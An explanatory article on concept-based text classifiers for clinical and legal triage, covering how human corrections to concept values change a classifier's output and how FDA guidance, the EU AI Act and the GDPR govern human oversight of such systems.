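# Human oversight of concept-based text classifiers in medicine and law

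## How a concept-based text classifier works and how a person corrects it

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as urgent and routine messages, or files that are relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit. Most current classifiers go from the words to the category through a neural network whose internal numbers have no meaning for a reader. A concept-based classifier adds a readable step in between. It first estimates which properties, called concepts, the document has from a fixed list, and then computes the category, or label, from those estimates alone. For messages that patients send to a clinic, the list might include "reports chest pain" and "asks for a prescription refill". If the classifier misses the chest pain, a nurse can correct that one entry and immediately get a new label. Researchers call this kind of classifier a concept bottleneck model (CBM),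 because all the information used to compute the label has to pass through the concepts, and they call the nurse's correction a test-time intervention.

The design is most appealing for high-stakes decisions, in which an error can seriously harm a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. Those three interests come from the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, as worded in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop a system while it is in use. The Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, and the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system. A correction is more precise than any of these actions because it changes only one of the grounds for the output.

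A time-critical decision is one that somebody has to make before they can fully review its basis. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, similarly says in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software that a clinician performing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The definition doesn't set a number of minutes, and probably shouldn't, because five minutes is enough to review a two-line message but far too little for a three-hundred-page case file.

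Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. According to the FDA, this happens because users have no time to consider other information. So people are least likely to look for errors when a correction would matter most. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no prompt came. For example, a nurse makes an error of omission by leaving a heart attack patient in the routine queue because the software raised no flag.

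### From text to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), reviving an older idea that ordinary neural networks had surpassed in accuracy. The classifier has two parts. The concept detector $g$ maps a text $x$ to a list of probabilities $q = g(x)$, one for each of $k$ concepts. The readout $f$ maps that list to the label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Koh and colleagues worked with images, using ten clinical concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, for knee X-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of 200 bird species.

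For a person's corrections to work reliably, the readout must take only the concepts as input. Engineers sometimes train a network to predict the concepts and the label separately from the same input. Editing a concept in such a network doesn't change the label, because the label doesn't depend on the concepts. Others give the readout both the concepts and the raw input. An edit then has some effect, but the readout can still get the old answer from the raw input. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly change a single concept in a model with such a side channel.

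For text, the detector is normally a language model. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, added a small layer to models such as BERT that turned the model's internal representation of a restaurant review into values for food, ambiance and service. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put a concept layer on top of RoBERTa and GPT-2 and computed the label as a weighted sum of the concept activations. A newer variant trains no detector. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a large language model receives the document with a list of features and returns a 1 or a 0 for each, and a logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum, turns those values into a label. Most of these designs rely on an explicit list of concepts or, as *Gated Concept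 Adapters* (2026) describes the field, on a single concept stage near the output. This is a weakness for some purposes, but it helps human oversight because a person has only one place to check.

Classifying text through concepts need not reduce accuracy much. On four public datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, Sun and colleagues' classifier came within about half a percentage point of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. But part of that result depends on a questionable training step. ChatGPT had proposed concepts for each class separately, and the step set a concept's score to zero in every training text from another class. Without this step, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average. In a clinic's classifier, the same step would set the "chest pain" score to zero in all training messages labeled "routine", including those that mention chest pain, so the score would no longer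 measure quite what its name suggests.

Koh and colleagues set out three ways to train the two parts, and the choice affects what happens later when somebody makes a correction.

- Independent training fits the detector to concept labels and, separately, fits the readout to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits the detector first and then fits the readout to the detector's estimates.
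- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the error on the label and the error on the concepts.

Independent training fits the readout only to true concept values, which are what a person's corrections supply. On the X-rays, it had the lowest error of the three training methods once true values replaced all ten concepts, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. Joint training had a clearer advantage when Tan and colleagues compared language models without corrections. It predicted both labels and concepts better on restaurant and film reviews, and they made it their default. If reviewers are expected to correct the classifier often, that is a reason to prefer independent training and accept a small loss on the documents that nobody checks.

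### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

A concept-based classifier is inherently interpretable, meaning that it computes its predictions from parts that a person can read. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Many explanations of text classifiers are post-hoc, such as highlights over the words to which the network gave the most attention. Tan and colleagues cite work that found that such highlights do not faithfully reflect what the model computes, and they also consider word-level explanations hard to read.

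For oversight, the more important difference is that a post-hoc explanation usually gives a person nothing to edit. Koh and colleagues tested this with probes, small models that try to recover a concept from the internal activations of a finished network. On the bird photographs, the probes got 9 percent of concept values wrong, compared with 3 percent for a bottleneck. Even a good probe, which identifies the activations that go with "bone spur", would not show how to alter them to change that concept without changing others.

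That second objection has weakened since. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) devised a way to correct a network that has no concept layer. They train a probe to read concept values from the network's activations, then search for activations close to the original ones that give the values the user wants. The rest of the network computes a new label from the altered activations. On chest X-rays, networks fine-tuned for this purpose responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Inherently interpretable models are therefore no longer the only ones that can accept a correction. With a concept bottleneck model, though, a person can still work out in advance what an edit will do, at least if the readout is simple. The evidence for the newer method also comes from images and synthetic tables, not from text.

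### What one correction does to the score

The arithmetic is simplest when the readout is a weighted sum. Each concept $j$ has a weight $w_j$, there is a constant $b$, and the score is

$$s = b + w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_k q_k.$$

For a yes-or-no label, the logistic function turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose now that a person establishes the true value $c_j$ of one concept, which is 1 if the document has it and 0 if not. Putting $c_j$ in the place of $q_j$ alters a single term of the sum, from $w_j q_j$ to $w_j c_j$, and therefore

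$$s_{\text{new}} = s + w_j\,(c_j - q_j).$$

The score moves by the size of the detector's mistake times the weight of the concept. Several corrections simply add up.

A hypothetical classifier flags urgent messages to a clinic. It has four concepts and a constant of −1.8, and it flags a message when the probability of urgency reaches 0.5. A patient writes that she has had heavy pressure behind her breastbone since breakfast, and also asks for more blood pressure tablets. The concept detector recognizes the timing and the request for tablets but misses the chest pain, perhaps because the patient never used the word "pain".

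| Concept | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports chest pain | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reports breathlessness | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Symptoms began today | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests a refill | −1.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, and the constant brings the score to −1.6. That corresponds to an urgency probability of 0.17, so the message goes to the routine queue. A nurse who reads the first sentence sets chest pain to 1. The correction raises the score by (1 − 0.1) × 2.0 = 1.8, to 0.2. The probability rises to 0.55, slightly above the threshold.

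The weight on refill requests is negative because messages that contain them tend to be routine, not because asking for tablets makes a chest complaint less dangerous. Koh and colleagues make the same point with the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it, and replacing a wrong value for swelling with the right one can still improve the prediction. A person who corrects a value changes an entry in the model and makes no claim about cause and effect in the patient.

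The effect of a correction also depends on the starting score. Adding the same 1.8 points to a score of −6 would raise the probability from about 0.2 percent to 1.5 percent, which would not change the label.

Real systems depart from this arithmetic in a few ways. Where a language model returns only ones and zeros, a correction moves the score by the full weight of the concept, and the reviewer cannot see how unsure the detector was. Where the readout takes raw detector scores instead of probabilities, "present" has no natural value. Koh and colleagues had this problem with the birds, so they marked an attribute as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the values in the training data, and as absent by setting it to the 5th. When they retrained the joint model so that its readout took probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without any corrections rose from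 19.9 to 22.4 percent. The activations in the classifier of Sun and colleagues are not probabilities either, so a clinic that adopted it would have to choose a similar convention.

A readout can also be a small neural network, and then the effect of one concept depends on the others and the formula no longer holds. On the X-rays, corrections helped more when the readout was a three-layer network than when it was a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is one result on one dataset, but it suggests that a nurse's corrections may sometimes help less when the readout uses arithmetic she can follow.

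The formula treats $c_j$ as the true value. Laguna and colleagues note that the new value may instead reflect what the user believes, and most published experiments avoid this problem by copying correct values from the dataset. With correct values, replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In practice, a tired nurse may enter wrong values, and even true values can make a prediction worse.

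One objection to correcting concepts is that the nurse who has read about the pressure behind the breastbone already knows the message is urgent and could just change the label. Laguna and colleagues reply, with doctors in mind, that the relation between concepts and outcome is often nonlinear and may be unknown to the user. Koh and colleagues add that some people can recognise a concept more easily than the label. For example, a walker may see the colour of a bird's wing but be unable to name the species. These replies are more convincing for X-rays and birds than for a two-sentence message and a readout with four weights. Corrections to text seem most useful where the reviewer can establish a fact but lacks the training to weigh it, like a receptionist who handles the clinic's inbox, or where the label depends on more facts than anyone can comfortably combine in their head.

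### Why speed matters

For a correction to affect a decision, the detector has to run and the reviewer has to notice a possible error, check the entry against the text and change it before the decision is made. Recomputing the weighted sum takes no noticeable time, so the earlier steps account for almost all of the delay.

Using a language model to label concepts can add delay. When Sun and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model label the concepts in their datasets, a thousand texts took 8.8 hours, or about 32 seconds each. Their own detector needs no such queries once trained, and newer methods get all the concept labels in a single response. A clinic could probably accept a half-minute delay per message, but an emergency dispatcher could not.

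The larger burden is human reading time, which grows with the list. Sun and colleagues used between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. Researchers now often request fewer. The prompt in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026), for example, specifies 30 to 100 per task. At two seconds per concept, a reviewer would need one minute to read 30 concepts, about seven minutes for 208, and nearly sixteen for 476. A patient's 100-word message takes about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. On those assumptions, a reviewer who intends to check every concept would do better to read the message instead.

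Two seconds is enough time to read a concept's name and predicted value, but not to check whether the value is right. Tan and colleagues observe that a person may have to read an entire text to label one concept in it. This is especially true when the concept is absent. A single phrase can show that a patient reports chest pain, but a person has to read the whole message to confirm that she does not.

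A concept list can therefore save time only if the reviewer checks a small part of it, or if the document is long and the interface shows the passage behind each entry. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes the first condition in its definition of a correction by setting a budget $b$, the maximum number of concepts a person may change in any one case. For a nurse with a full inbox, the budget might be one or two, so it matters a good deal which entries she checks first. In the example, the entry that needed correcting contributed least to the score.

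## What regulators require of the software and of the people overseeing it

In the United States, how many seconds a nurse has to check an entry helps determine whether a classifier of patient messages counts as a medical device. European law focuses less on time and more on what the person overseeing the software can understand, change and stop. Legislators in both places wrote rules for software in general, so anyone who deploys a concept-based classifier has to work out how the duties apply to it.

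### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a corrected version on 29 January. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

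1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
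4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

A text classifier usually meets the FDA's criteria on inputs, because the agency counts symptoms, discharge summaries and the written report of a radiology study as medical information. A program that reads a radiologist's sentence about a lesion can meet these criteria, but one that measures the lesion in the image cannot. A classifier that combined nursing notes with hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings would fail criterion 1, because the FDA treats those readings as a pattern.

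Criterion 3 is harder to meet because the recommendation has to go to a health care professional, by which the FDA means someone with a licence, registration or certificate to administer care. Receptionists are among the people whom corrections could help most, but they would not normally qualify, so a classifier that made its recommendations to them would apparently fail the criterion.

The recommendation must also not replace the clinician's judgment. A list of options meets this requirement, but a specific diagnostic output or directive does not. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

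One of the FDA's examples closely resembles a concept-based classifier. The software assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, the duration of their symptoms and documented findings. A concept detector could extract all of these from a clinic letter, and a readout could weigh them. If the patients instead have acute back pain after an accident and may need immediate treatment, the FDA regards the software as a device, even though the code could be the same.

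### What independent review involves

Readable concepts are most useful for criterion 4. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended use, users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The agency believes that knowing how the logic applied to the patient helps a professional judge a recommendation. If the classifier uses a weighted sum, a table of concepts and their contributions shows this. The FDA also wants makers to avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first, so a single list of several hundred concepts would be a poor way to comply.

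A concept list can satisfy only part of the criterion, as a mammography example shows. The software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The use is not time-critical, and the maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still considers the software a device because the clinician cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. A concept-based version would reveal the variables and partly disclose the inputs. It would not help the clinician assess the data, because a readable prediction doesn't show whether the ten sites had patients like the clinician's own.

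The usual design does not meet the recommendation about missing data well, because it gives each concept a single probability. A low value for "reports chest pain" can mean that the patient denied having any or that she didn't mention it. In the second case the information is missing, and a nurse may want to phone her to get it. To distinguish the two cases, the designer would have to add a separate value for "not stated" and decide how the readout uses it.

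### Time-critical use

The FDA's 2022 version of the guidance discussed time-critical use under criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the agency moved it to criterion 4. The National Law Review pointed out at least one place where the January guidance still tied time-critical use to criterion 3, possibly by oversight. According to the revision note of 29 January, the FDA then deleted references to time-critical decision-making on two pages. Several of the guidance's examples still give "Criterion 3 or 4" as the ground for failure without separating the reasons. The example of an insulin calculator for diabetic patients does separate them. The calculator fails criterion 3 because its user is not a professional, and criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

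Covington concludes that the overall approach has not changed, which is correct about the outcome, since software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. But the reason for that outcome now applies directly to concept-based classifiers. A developer may argue that its classifier shows every ground for its output, but readable concepts do not qualify the software for the exemption when there is no time to review them, as the FDA assumes is the case in urgent work.

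The allowance for a single appropriate recommendation does not help either, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria. The FDA would extend it to software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, but not if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

A classifier that flags possible heart attacks in a clinic's inbox is therefore probably a device, even if its four concepts are easy to understand. The FDA counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Working from text doesn't exempt it. The agency also lists as a device a tool that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. Makers can still sell these products, but they have to follow device rules, which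 can include getting clearance first.

A developer could fairly object that a two-sentence message needs no separate explanation because a nurse can review it in seconds. The statutory criterion does not mention time, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review. The agency also says that some developers may need usability tests to determine whether they meet criterion 4. A developer could run such a test with wrong concept values and a realistic time limit, and count how many of the errors nurses found. Good results would support the objection, but it would still contradict the agency's stated position.

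The FDA has not defined "time-critical". In its examples, a prediction for the next 24 hours is time-critical, but an estimate of mortality 90 days after a lung transplant, used for planning, is not. A message that needs an answer within three days falls between the two. Covington notes that the agency left questions about this from 2022 unanswered. The FDA also considers how far the software automates the task but gives no threshold. Because the criteria concern intended use, it is unclear how they apply when a maker says its tool is for non-urgent use but a clinic gives each nurse ten seconds per message.

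### Which classifiers are high-risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the rest on the deployer, such as the hospital or court that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

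A classifier is high-risk under the product route if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the EU's device rules also require an outside body to assess the device. Those rules usually require such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so many clinical text classifiers will be high-risk.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It includes software that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for sending help or triages emergency patients. The European Commission suggests that emergency communication can include text messages. In its examples, the list covers a program that checks calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge severity, but not one that transcribes calls and picks out relevant keywords, because that program does not evaluate the call.

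A concept detector by itself is rather like the transcription program, but adding the readout makes it a triage tool. A provider could not avoid the high-risk class by selling the two separately, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

Software that sorts messages in an ordinary clinic inbox is harder to classify. The inbox is not an emergency call center, and the Commission leaves appointment scheduling off the list, but the list includes tools that prioritise patients in emergency departments. The software's provider should probably first determine whether the product is a medical device, and then check Annex III.

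For the administration of justice, Annex III covers software meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Under the draft, a classifier that suggests to a judge how the law applies to a pending case is high-risk. The same program falls outside this entry when a party's lawyer uses it, because the lawyer does not act on the court's behalf, though professional duties still apply. An expert appointed by the court may count as acting for it, but an expert hired by a party does not.

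Software that extracts facts without predicting anything can face lighter rules. The Commission describes a system for repetitive cases that extracts and groups the relevant facts, searches for similar decisions and prepares text for the judgment. The whole system is high-risk, but the part that extracts and groups facts could be exempt if it stood alone, because it only prepares the judge's assessment. A program that sorts new claims into contract or inheritance cases could be exempt too, but not if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even when court staff review the recommendation. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

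A court that wants only the table of concepts and no predicted label may have lighter duties, depending largely on the concepts. Whether a contract has a written notice clause is a fact that a program can extract. But deciding whether the notice period was unreasonable requires interpreting the law, so a detector for that concept would probably count as assisting the judge.

Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's risk class because, according to the Commission's draft, the class depends on the system's purpose. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) lists this among the draft's main points for businesses. Human involvement can help a provider argue for a lower class only as evidence that the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. A program that alerts a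 call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue remains high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision. Similarly, letting a nurse correct every concept would not lower a classifier's risk class.

The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are still a draft. Its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. In *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected adoption by the end of the year, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reported in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that it had found no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

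### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests measures for each ability in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). A concept-based classifier helps a great deal with some of these abilities but hardly at all with others.

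Under point (a), overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for malfunctions. The concept list helps by showing what the classifier cannot take into account. If "pain spreading to the arm" is not on the list, that symptom has no effect of its own on the label. The provider has to measure how often the detector gets each concept wrong, because the list does not show this. Once the system is running, a log of corrections can help overseers find malfunctions. For example, if nurses keep changing "reports chest pain" from 0 to 1, the detector is missing cases. But the log does not include errors that nobody notices, and a month with few corrections may mean only that the nurses were too busy to make them.

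Point (b) requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias. The architecture does not ensure this, and whether readable concepts make people more watchful has to be tested. AESIA recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test its users. Such a mode is easy to build with concepts. The provider takes an old message that reports chest pain, sets the chest pain concept to 0 and records whether the nurse restores it. Archived messages are safer than live ones because missing a planted error in a live message could leave a patient waiting.

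The design does best on point (c), which concerns interpreting the output correctly. AESIA's suggestions include adapting the language to the user and giving counterfactuals, which state what would have led to a different result. With a weighted sum, counterfactuals can be worked out by simple arithmetic, as in the clinic example, where setting chest pain to 1 led to a different queue. The provider would still have to explain some things that the numbers don't make obvious, such as why a refill request counts against urgency.

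Under point (d), the overseer must be free to ignore the system or to override or reverse its output. Being able to correct concepts does not fully meet this requirement. Suppose a nurse knows from an earlier call that a patient tends to play down his symptoms. The system gets all four concepts right and labels his message "routine", but she wants it in the urgent queue. If she can edit only the concepts, she has to enter something false to get the right result. The false entry then stays in the patient's file and may end up in the next training set. The interface needs a direct override of the label, preferably with a field for the reason, and later recalculations must not undo the override.

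Point (e) concerns intervening in the system's operation or halting it in a safe state. Correcting an output affects only one case, so if the detector starts to fail after a software update, somebody has to be able to switch it off for every message at once. For an inbox, a safe state might mean that messages appear in order of arrival and staff read them all. The clinic has to supply the staff for this, even if the provider supplies the stop button. AESIA treats points (d) and (e) together, as matters of how an organisation places people in the process or above it.

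Article 14 does not set a minimum time for review, but oversight would be hard to call effective if overseers had no time to use these abilities. The FDA is also concerned about lack of time, which in the United States makes the software a device. In the EU, the system is already high-risk, and a lack of time instead suggests that the provider or deployer has not done enough to make oversight effective.

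### Instructions, staff and explanations

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known risks and the oversight measures. For a concept-based classifier, useful instructions would give error rates for each concept as well as for the label. A nurse told only that overall accuracy is 95 percent would not know if the detector missed a third of the messages that report breathlessness. The instructions should also define each concept, because two nurses who disagree about whether "heavy pressure" counts as chest pain will correct the same entry in opposite directions.

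Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In a clinic, authority means that the nurse can move a message to the urgent queue without asking anyone. The Article does not mention time, but a deployer that gives each overseer far more messages than she can read is hardly supporting her. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it uses the system.

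Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A saved table of concepts contains much of this information, provided that it keeps the original values, the corrections and the final label separate. If a nurse overrode the label for a reason not recorded in the table, the table alone would misrepresent the decision. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only through the product route, so many medical devices fall outside it.

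### When the European duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. A triage tool that is not a medical device may therefore have to comply eight months before one that is.

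The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the right in that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define them. People probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027.

The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one such standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. AESIA had named a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as the one to watch. For now, providers have to show for themselves that their oversight measures are good enough. They cannot count on another delay, because legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards.

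Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether adding ten concepts or retraining the detector would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities, which could include courts and public hospitals, must comply even without such a change. The Commission's draft gives their deadline as 2 August 2030.

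### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case only with suitable safeguards.

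Article 22 may apply to a clinic's classifier even if a nurse can correct it, given the Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The referring court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

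The ruling concerned a score passed to another company, so applying it to a nurse and a classifier in the same clinic is an inference. But if nurses follow the routine label in nearly every case without opening the message, a court could conclude that the classifier decides who waits. In their guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities similarly require meaningful human review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Records of how often staff open a message, how long they spend on it and how often they change something would be better evidence of such review than the existence of an edit button. A low rate of changes proves little without an estimate of how many errors there were to find.

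*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

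A concept-based classifier can provide part of such an explanation with almost no extra work. The readout shows what would have happened if the chest pain value had been 1. But the patient supplied only a message, and she may want to know whether the words "chest pain" would have got her a faster answer than "heavy pressure behind my breastbone". That depends on the detector, which is normally a neural network that nobody can read. The clinic can run the reworded message through the system and report the result, but it could do the same with an opaque classifier.

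In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and does not settle the matter. Anyone designing a process around Article 22 should check the proposal's status.

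### Does the law require inherently interpretable models?

The texts of these rules do not support the claim, sometimes made by developers and researchers, that organisations must use inherently interpretable models in high-stakes settings. In the European Commission's consolidated version, Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which covers separate explanation methods as well as readable models. The FDA lists machine learning among the approaches that a maker may describe, and asks for adequate background information however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court required an intelligible explanation and left the type of model to the company.

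In a non-binding guide, AESIA writes that developers must design a system so that people can interpret its reasoning mechanisms as well as its results. This comes closer to a requirement about the model itself. The Court of Justice was stricter in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 case about screening air passengers. It ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human involvement, and it worried that opaque software could deprive people of an effective legal remedy. The judgment interpreted a directive that requires the criteria to be set in advance, so it does not establish a general rule for clinics and courts.

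A general requirement of full interpretability would also exclude most concept-based classifiers, since their detectors are opaque. The existing rules do seem to require that an explanation be true. An organisation would find it hard to satisfy the Court's phrase about the principles "actually applied" with highlighted words that have little to do with how the network reached its result. If the final step is readable, the organisation can more easily prove that its account of the path from concepts to label is accurate. For the path from text to concepts, it needs test results, as do organisations using other classifiers.

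The table lists the main duties and the evidence that would show compliance for a concept-based classifier. Some of this evidence is a practical suggestion rather than a legal requirement. The AI Act duties apply only to high-risk systems, from the dates given above.

| Duty | Evidence needed | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device status | Statement of use, users and patients; plain account of inputs, data and validation; grounds for saying that the use is not time-critical | Software maker |
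| Risk classification under the AI Act | Written assessment of the intended purpose, covering detector and readout together | Provider |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Definition and error rate of each concept; accuracy of the label; known failures | Provider, with a copy at the deployer |
| Understanding, monitoring and interpretation (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Tests in which intended users explain outputs correctly; log of corrections; regular checks of uncorrected cases | Provider for the tests, deployer for the log and checks |
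| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Training records; share of planted concept errors that staff find within their normal time | Deployer, with a test mode from the provider |
| Override and stop (Article 14(4)(d) and (e)) | Proof that staff can change the label directly; rehearsed procedure for working without the system | Provider for the controls, deployer for the procedure |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | Names, qualifications and written authority; workload per person; logs for at least six months | Deployer |
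| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Original concept values, corrections, final label and the person's own reasons, stored separately | Deployer |
| Limits on solely automated decisions (Article 22 GDPR) | Legal basis where the decision is automated; otherwise records of review time and changes, compared with an estimated error rate | Organisation that controls the data, possibly including a supplier of scores |
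| Information about the logic involved (Article 15 GDPR) | Short explanation in plain language, with a tested example of what would have changed the result | Organisation that controls the data |

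## Choosing the concepts and building the classifier

Under European and American rules, the developer chooses the type of model and has to judge whether readable concepts are worth their drawbacks. If the developer uses them, what a nurse can later correct depends largely on which concepts are included and how the detector learns to recognise them.

### Whether to use an inherently interpretable model

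The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed could replace the model. A user cannot tell whether a given case is one of these.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of prior offences. One of her example models predicts rearrest from a few rules about age, sex and prior offences, about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred inputs, and she warns that typing errors in them easily go unnoticed. This is the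 part of her argument most relevant to human correction, since people can only fix an input if they can see it and see that it matters.

Her point about accuracy applies only partly to text. A patient's message has no meaningful columns until the concept detector extracts them, and the detector doesn't meet her standard.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue for relying on thorough validation, including on patients from other places, where people now rely on explanations. They argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the network but not how the network used it, so the clinician fills the gap with her own assumptions. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism they only partly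 understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

They mainly criticize post-hoc methods, which Rudin also rejects, so the two positions are closer than they look. The remaining disagreement is about what validation can do. Validation can show that a classifier misses 5 percent of urgent messages, but not which of today's messages it missed. Readable concepts might let a nurse identify those messages, if she has time to look. This also needs to be validated, and if corrections don't improve decisions, a more accurate opaque model is better for patients.

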